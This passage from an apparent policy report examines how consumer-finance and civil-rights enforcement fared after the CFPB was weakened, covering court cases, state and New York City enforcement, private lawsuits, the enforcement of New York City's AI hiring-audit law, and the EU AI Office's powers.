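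The Senate's power to confirm leaders has also been a weak check. Federal law limits how long an acting official can serve, but a nomination extends that limit. When the Senate let an earlier nomination for CFPB director lapse, Vought gained another 210 days, American Banker reported. The administration admitted that the nomination was a way around the time limit, according to Berry (2026), in *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*. Vought thus ran the agency until August 2026 without a Senate vote on him for that job.

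### When judges order enforcement

The clearest example of judges making a reluctant agency enforce a law began in 1970. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act allowed the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to cut off federal money to schools that discriminated by race, but the department largely stopped doing this under Richard Nixon. It had told ten states that their college systems were segregated and asked each for a desegregation plan. Five states ignored the request and five sent inadequate plans, but the department kept funding all ten.

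In *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to act. The judges accepted that officials may choose among cases, but found that the department had adopted a general policy that amounted to abandoning its duty and was giving public money to schools that broke the law.

The case continued for another 17 years. The department obtained desegregation plans from several states, and later orders set deadlines for handling complaints and extended them to sex and disability discrimination. In 1982 the trial judge found that the government had missed many of the deadlines. The appeals court ended the case in 1990, in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then one of its judges. It held that Congress had not authorized a suit over an agency's enforcement as a whole, and that students could sue their schools instead.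 *Adams* produced enforcement, but only with years of supervision by a judge, and nothing kept the deadlines in force once that ended. The orders governed the Office for Civil Rights, whose staff the Education Department paid to stay at home in 2025.

By 1990 the Supreme Court had made another case like *Adams* unlikely. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for a purpose it had never approved. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal, because an agency knows its resources and priorities best and because declining to act doesn't coerce anybody. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency guidelines for choosing which cases to pursue. In a footnote citing *Adams*, the Court also left room for review when an agency expressly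 adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities.

Officials can usually avoid that exception by setting priorities instead of refusing outright to enforce the law. The CFPB can point to one new case and about 70 planned examinations as evidence that it still does some enforcement, though very little. The EEOC's 2025 instruction to close every charge based solely on disparate impact comes closer to the exception, since it was a written order covering a whole category of violations. The agency would answer that it still enforces the rest of the Civil Rights Act's job provisions.

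A provision of the Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups used it against the Bureau of Land Management, which had failed to keep off-road vehicles from damaging land that Congress wanted preserved as possible wilderness. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges can order only discrete actions that the law requires. A broad duty to protect land did not qualify, because enforcing it would draw judges into running the agency day to day.

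That distinction makes it harder to force the CFPB to examine more companies, because Congress told it to supervise lenders but never said how many to examine. A suit about one stalled case is easier. After the two prison officers in Louisiana sued the EEOC, their case was moving again within two weeks.

Somebody must also have the right to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that the Biden administration was arresting fewer immigrants than a statute required. The Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. Five justices held that the states lacked standing, because a person or state normally has no legal interest in whether the government arrests or prosecutes somebody else. Those five left open what would happen if an administration wholly abandoned its duty. A borrower therefore can't usually make the government sue a lender, though some statutes let the borrower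 sue the lender directly.

### The suit over the CFPB's layoffs

The National Treasury Employees Union and several consumer and civil-rights groups sued in February 2025 to stop the administration from dismantling the CFPB. They did not ask for any particular investigation. On March 28, Jackson found that they would probably succeed in showing that the administration could not, on its own, eliminate an agency that Congress had created. Her preliminary injunction barred mass layoffs and the destruction of records, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. It also allowed the agency to fire employees only for their own performance or misconduct.

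In April an appeals panel loosened the ban and let the agency lay off employees if it first assessed each case and found that it did not need them for its legal duties. Within a week the agency sent notices to almost 1,500 people. Jackson stopped those layoffs the next day, and later that month the panel restored the full ban.

On August 15, 2025, the panel reversed Jackson's injunction by two votes to one. The majority held that employees had to take complaints about lost jobs through the civil service system. The other plaintiffs were challenging an overall decision to shut the agency down, which nobody had issued as an order. The majority thought courts could review only specific actions. On that reasoning, an administration could escape review by dismantling an agency piece by piece. Freeman and Jacobs had warned of this gap in the law four years earlier.

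The reversal never took effect. The appeals court held it back while the union sought a rehearing, and in December the full court agreed to rehear the case and threw out the panel's decision. Eleven judges heard arguments on February 24, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

Before the ruling, the CFPB produced a smaller layoff plan that would cut the enforcement division from 137 people to 50 and the division that handles complaints and consumer education from 127 to 90. Congress ordered the agency to run a complaint system but never required a minimum number of lawsuits. The agency may have proposed deeper cuts to enforcement because a court would find it harder to object to them.

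On June 19, 2026, the full court refused to let the agency begin the cuts immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). It sent the plan to Jackson and asked her to decide whether recent developments, including the new plan and the agency's funding, should change the injunction. The court declined to give her a deadline and kept the larger appeal.

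In July, both sides asked Jackson to wait for a new director before deciding. She put the plan on hold until 60 days after the Senate confirms the nominee, Brian Johnson, or until January 3, 2027, if it hasn't confirmed him by then. Johnson is a Capital One executive who was the CFPB's deputy director during Trump's first term, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). He promised senators an "open mind" about staffing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026).

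On December 1, GAO still described the layoff plan as subject to litigation. If the January date passes without a confirmation, the hold will expire, but the agency will still need a court to lift or loosen the injunction. If the Senate confirms Johnson, he can drop the plan, change it or go back to court to defend it. After 22 months of litigation, no final ruling has settled how far a president may shrink an agency without Congress.

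The injunction couldn't make the remaining staff bring cases, and it left the agency other ways to push people out. In June 2026 Vought gave employees outside the Washington area until July 14 to accept a transfer to the new headquarters or lose their jobs. The building has room for about 550 people, almost exactly as many as the layoff plan would keep. That move is also on hold until a confirmed director can review it.

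Federal unions had more success against the layoffs that the administration announced during the 2025 government shutdown. In September 2026 the administration agreed to rescind the policy behind them, according to *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions* (Heckman, 2026). Congress had helped the unions by canceling the layoffs, whereas it had just cut the CFPB's funding.

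### Money that Congress has already voted

For agencies with ordinary budgets, the main safeguard is the Impoundment Control Act, the 1974 law against withholding money that Congress has approved. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money. The Government Accountability Office checks for violations, and its head can sue.

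In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money from several programs, including Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children. But GAO's findings do not release any money, and by the end of that year the office had sued under the Impoundment Control Act only once, in 1975.

The timing rules also have a gap. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire on September 30, well before the 45 days were over. Aid groups sued. On September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, partly because it thought the Act probably prevented private groups from bringing such a suit. The ruling was provisional, but the funds expired four days later.

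An agency can also let money lapse without asking anyone, as the Education Department did with part of its civil-rights office's budget. The Act is even less useful to the CFPB, whose director has to request its money. Congress would have to set a fixed amount before it could use the Act against a director who asks for too little.

### Duties specific enough to enforce

Freeman and Jacobs concluded in 2021 that the best defense against structural deregulation was political. In their paper *Structural Deregulation*, they propose that Congress write safeguards into statutes in advance and use its oversight powers afterwards. They admit that every option faces serious political hurdles and has significant drawbacks.

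Events since then mostly support them, but the court rulings also suggest how to write a safeguard. Judges are more willing to enforce a duty that names a particular action, so a law that requires a regulator to examine each large lender every two years should be easier to defend than one that tells it to supervise lenders. A law that tells a regulator to "oversee" AI systems without saying what it must inspect or when should be harder to defend for the same reason.

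Congress has tried to lock in enforcement at coal mines. Since 1977, federal law has required inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year. In fiscal 2006 they missed required inspections at 107 of 731 underground coal mines, or 15%, according to the Labor Department's inspector general, who blamed limited resources and a lack of attention from managers. The fixed number did not guarantee the inspections, but it let auditors count the missed ones, which they cannot do at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After several deadly accidents and the critical audit, the mine safety agency completed all of its required inspections in fiscal 2008.

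Fixed inspection quotas have drawbacks, though. Inspectors who must visit every mine four times have less time for the most dangerous ones, and the OSHA research showed how much an agency can gain by choosing its targets well. An agency can also meet a quota with superficial visits. A modest minimum would leave inspectors some time for the sites that evidence suggests are most dangerous, but only checks on the quality of inspections can prevent superficial visits.

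### Which devices worked

The Fed's duty to pay for the CFPB has held best, because judges rejected the administration's reason for stopping the payments. Fed governors have also kept their job protection so far. The union's suit has delayed the layoffs, and the CFPB still has about 1,000 employees, though its leaders wanted 200.

Job protection for the FTC's commissioners failed completely, and similar protections at other agencies will probably fail too. A simple majority in Congress was enough to reduce the funding level set by the CFPB's formula, and the Impoundment Control Act failed to save the foreign aid. Orders like those in *Adams* once made an agency enforce the law, but the courts have since made them very hard to obtain. The newer rulings have kept the CFPB funded and its staff employed, but have not required it to open any investigations.

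## Whether states, cities and private lawsuits can take over

Because the CFPB investigates so little, borrowers with complaints increasingly depend on other ways to enforce the law. State attorneys general can sue, a few cities have their own consumer agencies, and many federal statutes let injured people sue. The CFPB's leaders point to the states in particular when they argue that a smaller federal agency is enough.

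### What a state can enforce

Congress expected states to help enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a state attorney general can sue companies for violating the ban, and a state regulator can sue those it charters or licenses. They normally have to notify the CFPB first. The CFPB may join the case but can't block it.

Michigan used this power in 2026 against a defunct solar installer and the lenders that had financed its customers, according to *State Watch*, a law firm's roundup (Caton, 2026). The state alleges that the lenders often paid out before the panels were working, and that the prices included hidden fees. Michigan sued under the federal ban that private individuals can't enforce, so without its suit the borrowers would have had to rely on other laws.

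States have less power over national banks. They can enforce the CFPB's written rules against those banks, but not the ban itself, so when the CFPB repeals a rule, states can no longer enforce it against them. A national bank may also charge customers in any state the interest rate its home state allows. Twenty attorneys general asked federal regulators in 2026 not to give national charters to high-cost installment lenders, because a charter would let those lenders avoid state limits on interest. Oregon's attorney general is contesting banks' exemptions from state rules on interest and escrow accounts, according to Taylor in *AG Watch*.

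States can also strengthen their own laws. New York's main consumer statute used to cover only deception, but in December 2025 the state gave its attorney general power to pursue unfair and abusive practices too. New Jersey's attorney general published a statement on how hidden fees can violate existing state law, and the governor chose a former CFPB official, Christopher Peterson, to run the state's consumer division.

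### More cases, smaller sums

State attorneys general regulated consumer finance "more than ever" in 2025, according to *State AG Enforcement During CFPB Gap Predicts 2026 Trends* (Watson, Taylor and Arshad, 2026). The claim is plausible, but lawyers who advise companies have some reason to emphasize the risk of state enforcement, and no official national count of state cases exists to check the claim against.

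Caton's roundup for summer 2026 describes 17 lawsuits, settlements and licensing orders, while the CFPB brought one new case in almost two years. The state cases range from a $2,500 penalty against a mortgage lender in Alaska to a $45 million settlement between 46 attorneys general and a payments app. The amounts total about $87 million, including penalties and forgiven debt. By its own count, the CFPB has returned an average of about $375 million every three months since 2011. The roundup is selective and includes nothing from New York's own enforcers, so the true state total was higher, but it would have to be more than four times the roundup's total to match the CFPB's average.

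New York does better than most states. Its agencies recovered $237.7 million for consumers in 2025, according to an announcement by the governor that 100 Percent Bronx (2026), a local blog, reposted. More than $100 million came from unpaid wages and complaints to the state's utility regulator, neither of which the CFPB ever handled. The state's financial regulator returned the other $134 million, though some went to health care providers. New York has about 6% of the country's population, and 6% of the CFPB's usual annual total would be about $90 million. On that crude measure, New York's financial regulator looks like an adequate substitute for the CFPB within the state. But New York is a financial center with an unusually large regulator, and most states have no comparable agency.

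The CFPB has also made the states' work harder. GAO found that the CFPB had stopped coordinating and taking part in multistate examinations and had withdrawn from joint enforcement cases. When it dropped out of a case against the car lender Credit Acceptance in April 2025, New York continued alone. But a state can usually win money only for its own residents, so a joint case may no longer cover borrowers in other states once the CFPB withdraws.

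Some of the states' recent successes also depended on earlier federal work. The payments app's settlement with the 46 attorneys general reaffirms its promise to pay customers under a 2025 agreement with the CFPB. If the CFPB opens few investigations now, the states will have fewer such agreements to build on.

### The Acima case

The best example of states finishing work that the CFPB abandoned involves Acima, which finances furniture, appliances and other goods through rent-to-own agreements. The CFPB sued Acima in 2024 but dismissed the case with prejudice on March 6, 2025. Acima Leasing announced that the dismissal brought the matter "to an end".

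In November 2026 the rent-to-own finance company Acima agreed to a $183.5 million settlement with 43 states. They alleged that it had advertised a 90-day payment plan but automatically put customers on a 12-month plan that cost twice as much. The company will pay $43 million to customers and $10.5 million to the states, and will cancel $130 million that customers still owe, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $183.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Rent-to-Own Finance Company* (2026). It must also stop making it hard for customers to return goods and end their leases, and for ten years it must train the stores that offer its agreements. Acima admitted no wrongdoing, and a Pennsylvania court still had to approve the deal when the states announced it.

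The CFPB's dismissal therefore didn't protect Acima from the states. But the states had been investigating Acima since 2021, according to South Valley Ledger's *Utah joins 42 other states in a $183.5 million settlement* (2026), an automated local news report, so the case isn't evidence that they expanded their work to fill a gap. Reaching the settlement took 43 states five years. If the CFPB drops a case that no state has begun investigating, customers could wait just as long for a result.

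### New York City's agency

New York City has gone further than most cities. When Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, he put Samuel Levine in charge of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Levine had run consumer protection at the FTC under Joe Biden. The department licenses more than 45,000 businesses and enforces local laws, including those on deceptive sales, debt collection and workers' schedules.

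By April, New York City had filed five major lawsuits, sent nearly 60,000 compliance warnings and secured more than $9.3 million, according to *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Over half of the money came from three delivery apps that the city accused of underpaying workers. In March the city announced a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over the scheduling of more than 760 workers, about $2,000 each. It also secured $2.3 million from Walgreens and three other companies, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*.

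These results are good but not unprecedented. The department won $47.5 million in the year before Levine's first budget hearing, according to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial summary of the council's meetings. A single settlement with Starbucks accounted for $38.9 million of that. The remaining sum, roughly $8.6 million, is less than the department secured in Levine's first few months. Because one large case can reverse the comparison between the old leadership and the new, it will take several years to judge whether the department has improved.

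Most of the department's growth is also still to come. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in May that the department would gain 181 posts by fiscal 2029. At the time, it had filled 409 of its 561 authorized posts, so more than a quarter were empty. Levine called the plan the greatest investment in consumer and worker rights in the department's history. But according to Khafagy (2026), in *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency*, the department's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 was about $78.4 million, less than the $85.5 million it ended up with the year before and far below the $135 million Mamdani had promised as a candidate.

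The department needs the extra people. Its worker-protection office received 2,494 complaints in 2025 and had 13 investigators at the end of that year, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics*. That is about 190 complaints per investigator, although the office's 18 attorneys presumably handled some of them. Before Levine arrived, the department had also done little to enforce the city's law on AI hiring tools.

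New York City's consumer protection department also lacks some of the CFPB's powers. The city's consumer law prohibits "unconscionable" practices, such as charging people far more than something is worth, but the department must complete a lengthy rulemaking before it can challenge one, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A bill introduced in November 2026 would remove that requirement. The city also can't send examiners into banks, though many of America's largest have offices there.

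Civil rights enforcement has fared worse than consumer protection. Khafagy reports that the same budget would cut the city's Commission on Human Rights, which handles discrimination in jobs and housing, from $15.7 million to about $13.4 million. In 2024 the commission took an average of 593 days to close a case. A New Yorker who gives up on the EEOC may therefore face a long wait at the city commission, which would also have less money.

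Other cities may not be free to copy New York. A 2023 Texas law, for example, limits cities' power to make their own rules in areas that state law already covers, including finance and labor.

### What blocks private lawsuits

Private lawyers don't need a government budget, so they are the substitute least exposed to politics. Federal laws on credit reports, debt collection, electronic payments, lending discrimination, housing and jobs let injured people sue, but the general ban on unfair business practices that the FTC enforces does not.

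Since about 2011, suits under the Fair Credit Reporting Act have multiplied, while suits under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act have fallen by more than half. Because credit-reporting suits were already rising before the 2025 cuts, an increase afterward would be weak evidence that private lawyers are replacing the CFPB.

Many customers have signed away their right to go to court. Contracts for credit cards and bank accounts often contain arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually forbid customers to join together in a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration alone over $30, so a company that takes a small amount from each of a million customers may never have to return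 it.

In 2015 the CFPB found that, in six consumer finance markets, about 600 disputes a year went to the country's main arbitration provider for such cases, while class-action settlements made about 32 million people a year eligible for relief. Many of those people received little, but companies still had to pay. The CFPB then wrote a rule to preserve class actions, but Congress nullified it in 2017. Lawyers have since found a partial substitute for class actions: filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, so that the company owes millions in fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, as its own contract required.

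Arbitration clauses don't bind public enforcers, who can sue on behalf of people who signed them. The clauses also matter less in disputes about credit reports, since many victims have no contract with the credit bureau. Rebecca Sheppard, for example, could go straight to court over her ex-husband's loan.

She also had the kind of injury that federal courts recognize, because the mistake had affected her ability to get a home, but other people with errors in their credit files may not. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The company had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of warning in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled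 5–4 that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could recover damages for the false warnings. The majority reasoned that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside the company had seen the error. They might still be able to sue in a state court, which doesn't have to follow the federal rule on injury.

Civil-rights plaintiffs face further limits when they sue organizations that receive federal money. Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driver's license test only in English, arguing that it had a discriminatory effect on people born abroad. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. That left federal agencies to enforce the rules against discriminatory effects, and the Justice Department has now repealed its version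 of the regulations Sandoval relied on.

People who can prove intent may still find that a suit isn't worth bringing. A physical therapy clinic refused to provide a sign language interpreter for Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that she couldn't recover damages for emotional distress under the disability laws that apply to recipients of federal money. The reasoning extends to Title VI, and lower courts have generally applied it to sex discrimination in schools. A student whose school ignored racial harassment may have no medical bills or lost wages, so there may be little money to recover and few lawyers willing to take the case. The student can still ask a judge to order the school to change, but might graduate before the judge decides. The Education Department's civil-rights office used to investigate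 such students' complaints for free.

### Two buyers across a river

Suppose two people, one in Columbus, Georgia, and one across the river in Phenix City, Alabama, each used Acima to get a $1,000 refrigerator, expecting to pay it off in 90 days. If Acima put both on the 12-month plan without making that clear, each would end up paying $2,000.

Georgia joined the 43-state settlement. If the Columbus buyer is eligible and the court approves the deal, an administrator will contact her about a refund. She doesn't need to hire a lawyer or even file a complaint, though she may not get back the whole $1,000.

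Alabama isn't among the 43 states. Unless it has its own case or reaches its own deal, the Phenix City buyer has to act for herself. She can't sue under the federal ban on unfair practices, and the CFPB has permanently given up its claims. Alabama's own consumer law would let her sue, generally within a year of discovering the deception, and a court could award up to three times her loss plus legal fees. But if her agreement contains an arbitration clause, she would probably have to take a $1,000 dispute to an arbitrator on her own, and she may reasonably decide not to pursue it.

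Even people whose governments did act got different results. Washington, D.C., reached its own $4 million settlement with Acima in July 2026, which provides $3.7 million in relief to more than 10,000 residents, according to Congress Heights on the Rise's *What the $4 Million Acima Settlement Means for DC Consumers* (2026). Illinois customers will get $4.8 million through the 43-state deal, although Illinois has about 18 times as many people. The relief is roughly $5.30 per resident in Washington and 38 cents in Illinois. Washington may have negotiated better terms, or Acima may simply have had more customers per resident there. Either way, a customer's relief depended partly on where she lived, even though the CFPB had once challenged the same conduct in a single national case.

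### Looking before anyone complains

Lawsuits, whether public or private, usually start after people have lost money. By then the company may have no money left to repay them. Michigan reached a settlement over a company that bought people's homes and rented them back to the sellers, allegedly paying much less than it had promised. The company closed in 2024, around the time the investigation began, and its former customers will share an $85,000 fund. The CFPB could use a $1 penalty in its case against Synapse to give victims access to its national fund, but a state can't draw on that fund for its own cases.

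Supervision can catch a problem earlier, and states do some of it. One Illinois settlement in Caton's roundup came from a routine examination of an installment lender. When a Florida company applied for a California license, the state discovered that the company had already been lending there illegally. Since 2018, New York has required credit bureaus to register with its financial regulator, which can examine them. Colorado, Sheppard's home state, generally doesn't do this.

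States can't examine national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court let states sue those banks under state laws that federal law doesn't override, but it left routine oversight to federal regulators. If the CFPB stops checking how a large national bank treats its customers, a state usually has to wait for complaints, a leak or a news story before it has enough evidence to sue.

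In the TransUnion case, an examiner who found the faulty name matching could have pressed the company to fix all 8,185 files, including the 6,332 that no other business had seen. A federal court, by contrast, could compensate people only after TransUnion had sent out false warnings about them.

### The objection from industry

Companies complain that the rules vary from one enforcer to another. Vixio's *Competing Reports on CFPB Downsizing Signal Continued Volatility for Regulated Firms* warns that a smaller federal role may bring "fragmented oversight" and inconsistent enforcement.

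Newer products can face conflicting state rules. Minnesota has sued a company whose app advances money to workers before payday, alleging that it charges more than 300% a year when the state's limit on short-term loans is 50%. The company says the advances aren't loans because customers don't have to repay them. Under a law Nevada passed in 2023, advances from licensed providers are not loans. The same app could be a lawful service in one state and an illegal lender in another. AI companies may face similar conflicts. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, each in a state court, over its claims that ChatGPT was safe. The courts could reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

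Still, the states often reduce the problem by acting together. Oregon and Texas, despite their political differences, jointly led the settlement with the payments app. Acima must keep the same commitments in 43 states. A large company can also adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere, but a small lender may find it cheaper to leave a state, which would leave customers there with less choice.

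Congress could give companies a single standard by overriding state law, but that would weaken the states just as they are taking on more enforcement. In 2026 a coalition of 18 attorneys general opposed a federal privacy bill, arguing that it would replace stronger state protections with weaker ones. Dodd-Frank instead set a federal minimum and let states go further. But that minimum protects people in every state only if a federal agency enforces it. If none does, people in states with strong enforcers keep most of their protection, while people elsewhere have to rely on companies being cautious or find a lawyer.

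## How AI laws have been enforced, and what AI changes

The CFPB lost many of its enforcers, but New York City's Local Law 144 never had any of its own, because the city gave the department responsible for it no extra money or staff. The City Council passed the law, one of the first anywhere on AI in hiring, in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could in theory cost up to $547,500 a year.

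The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law. The Council relied on publicity to push employers toward fairer software.

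### Why silence may not be a violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched online for employers' audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a job seeker might find nothing. The second column of the table shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

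| Why a job seeker finds no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, if only the notice is missing |
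| It put the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the summary must be easy to find |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore run identical software and only one would need an audit, because its recruiters give the score more weight. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had kept them out of hiring for New York jobs. That company had changed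 its behavior because of the law, but outsiders couldn't have seen the change.

Some employers may also be hiding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients' lawyers may have had good reason to advise against posting, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, whereas a missing report risks only a city fine, and only if the city notices.

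Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits published by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although almost all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could verify it.

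Many audits also left out applicants who hadn't stated their sex or race. If the example above had another 50 applicants, all women who didn't give their sex and whom the tool rejected, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that when they allowed for missing applicants, tools that seemed to pass could often fail. A good published ratio may therefore be weak evidence that a tool is fair, though this finding doesn't prove the tools discriminated.

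### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved issues such as the quality of the companies' audits and the independence of their auditors. The city hasn't confirmed the violations, and one company may account for several.

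The true gap could be larger, because the 32 companies the department checked all came from lists of employers that had at least tried to comply by publishing an audit.

The department had received two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 help line by calling with complaints about hiring tools, and only three of 12 calls reached the right department, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from a technology vendor. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was unlikely to see much evidence because most of the test calls never reached it and most applicants can't tell that software rejected them.

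The department had warned the City Council that it was a poor fit for the job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. This isn't structural deregulation, since nobody weakened an agency that had been doing the work. But a lack of resources doesn't explain everything, because the city's technology office had agreed to help assess tools and the department rarely asked it to.

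According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part after the audit. It promised to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to create ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Those steps would have done the most to expose employers that stay silent.

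Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office thought it could act without a complaint. Both may be partly right. The department can read employers' websites and ask questions, but it may need more than that to learn how much weight a recruiter gives a score. WilmerHale notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which would help if that power extends to hiring cases.

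The department has since grown under Samuel Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Law firms and vendors have predicted tougher enforcement of Local Law 144, though they sell advice on complying with it. Almost three and a half years after the law took effect, the city doesn't appear to have announced any penalties under it. The department's February 2026 campaign to protect job seekers targeted employment agencies that charge illegal fees.

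Levine may also doubt that this kind of law works. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that more disclosure can protect people from companies with far more power and information. He prefers fixed rules about results, such as the city's minimum pay for app-based delivery workers, now more than $22 an hour including time spent waiting for orders. An inspector can compare a worker's pay with that number without knowing how the app's algorithm works. Fair hiring has no equally simple test. A ratio of 0.8 comes closest, but it is a rule of thumb and can mislead when a group has few applicants.

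Some newer proposals would make violations easier to notice or report. A Council bill from May 2026 would create an AI office inside the department with its own complaint portal, according to Hoodline (2026). In October the city proposed requiring companies that use customer-service chatbots to say so and let customers talk to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). That rule would be much easier to enforce than one on hidden scores, because customers will know at once if they can't reach a person.

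Other states have drawn different lessons from New York. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but keeps only its notices, not its bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). That is cheaper for employers but gives outsiders even less to check. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead made it a civil-rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers. It also requires employers to tell workers about the AI, but by June the state had postponed the rules on how to do so.

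### Europe's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act covers far more than hiring, and its main enforcer, the European Commission's AI Office, has much stronger powers. The office oversees general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. All providers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

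These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies faced no penalty during that year, but they knew when penalties would start. Most providers of the most advanced models signed a voluntary code of practice, and the AI Office held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. This is some evidence that companies prepare for enforcement they expect. But companies can sign a code without following it, and the Commission's account doesn't measure how well they complied.

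Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks and have models withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. The Commission still prefers the dialogues and says that in this respect "nothing changes". The CFPB's leaders also prefer cooperation to lawsuits. But unlike a company dealing with the CFPB, a company talking to the AI Office has little reason to assume that it will face nothing worse than talks.

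The office used its new powers quickly. On August 24 it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The requests concerned security and copyright, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Companies that don't answer, or that give incomplete or misleading answers, risk a fine. A request doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a provider yet.

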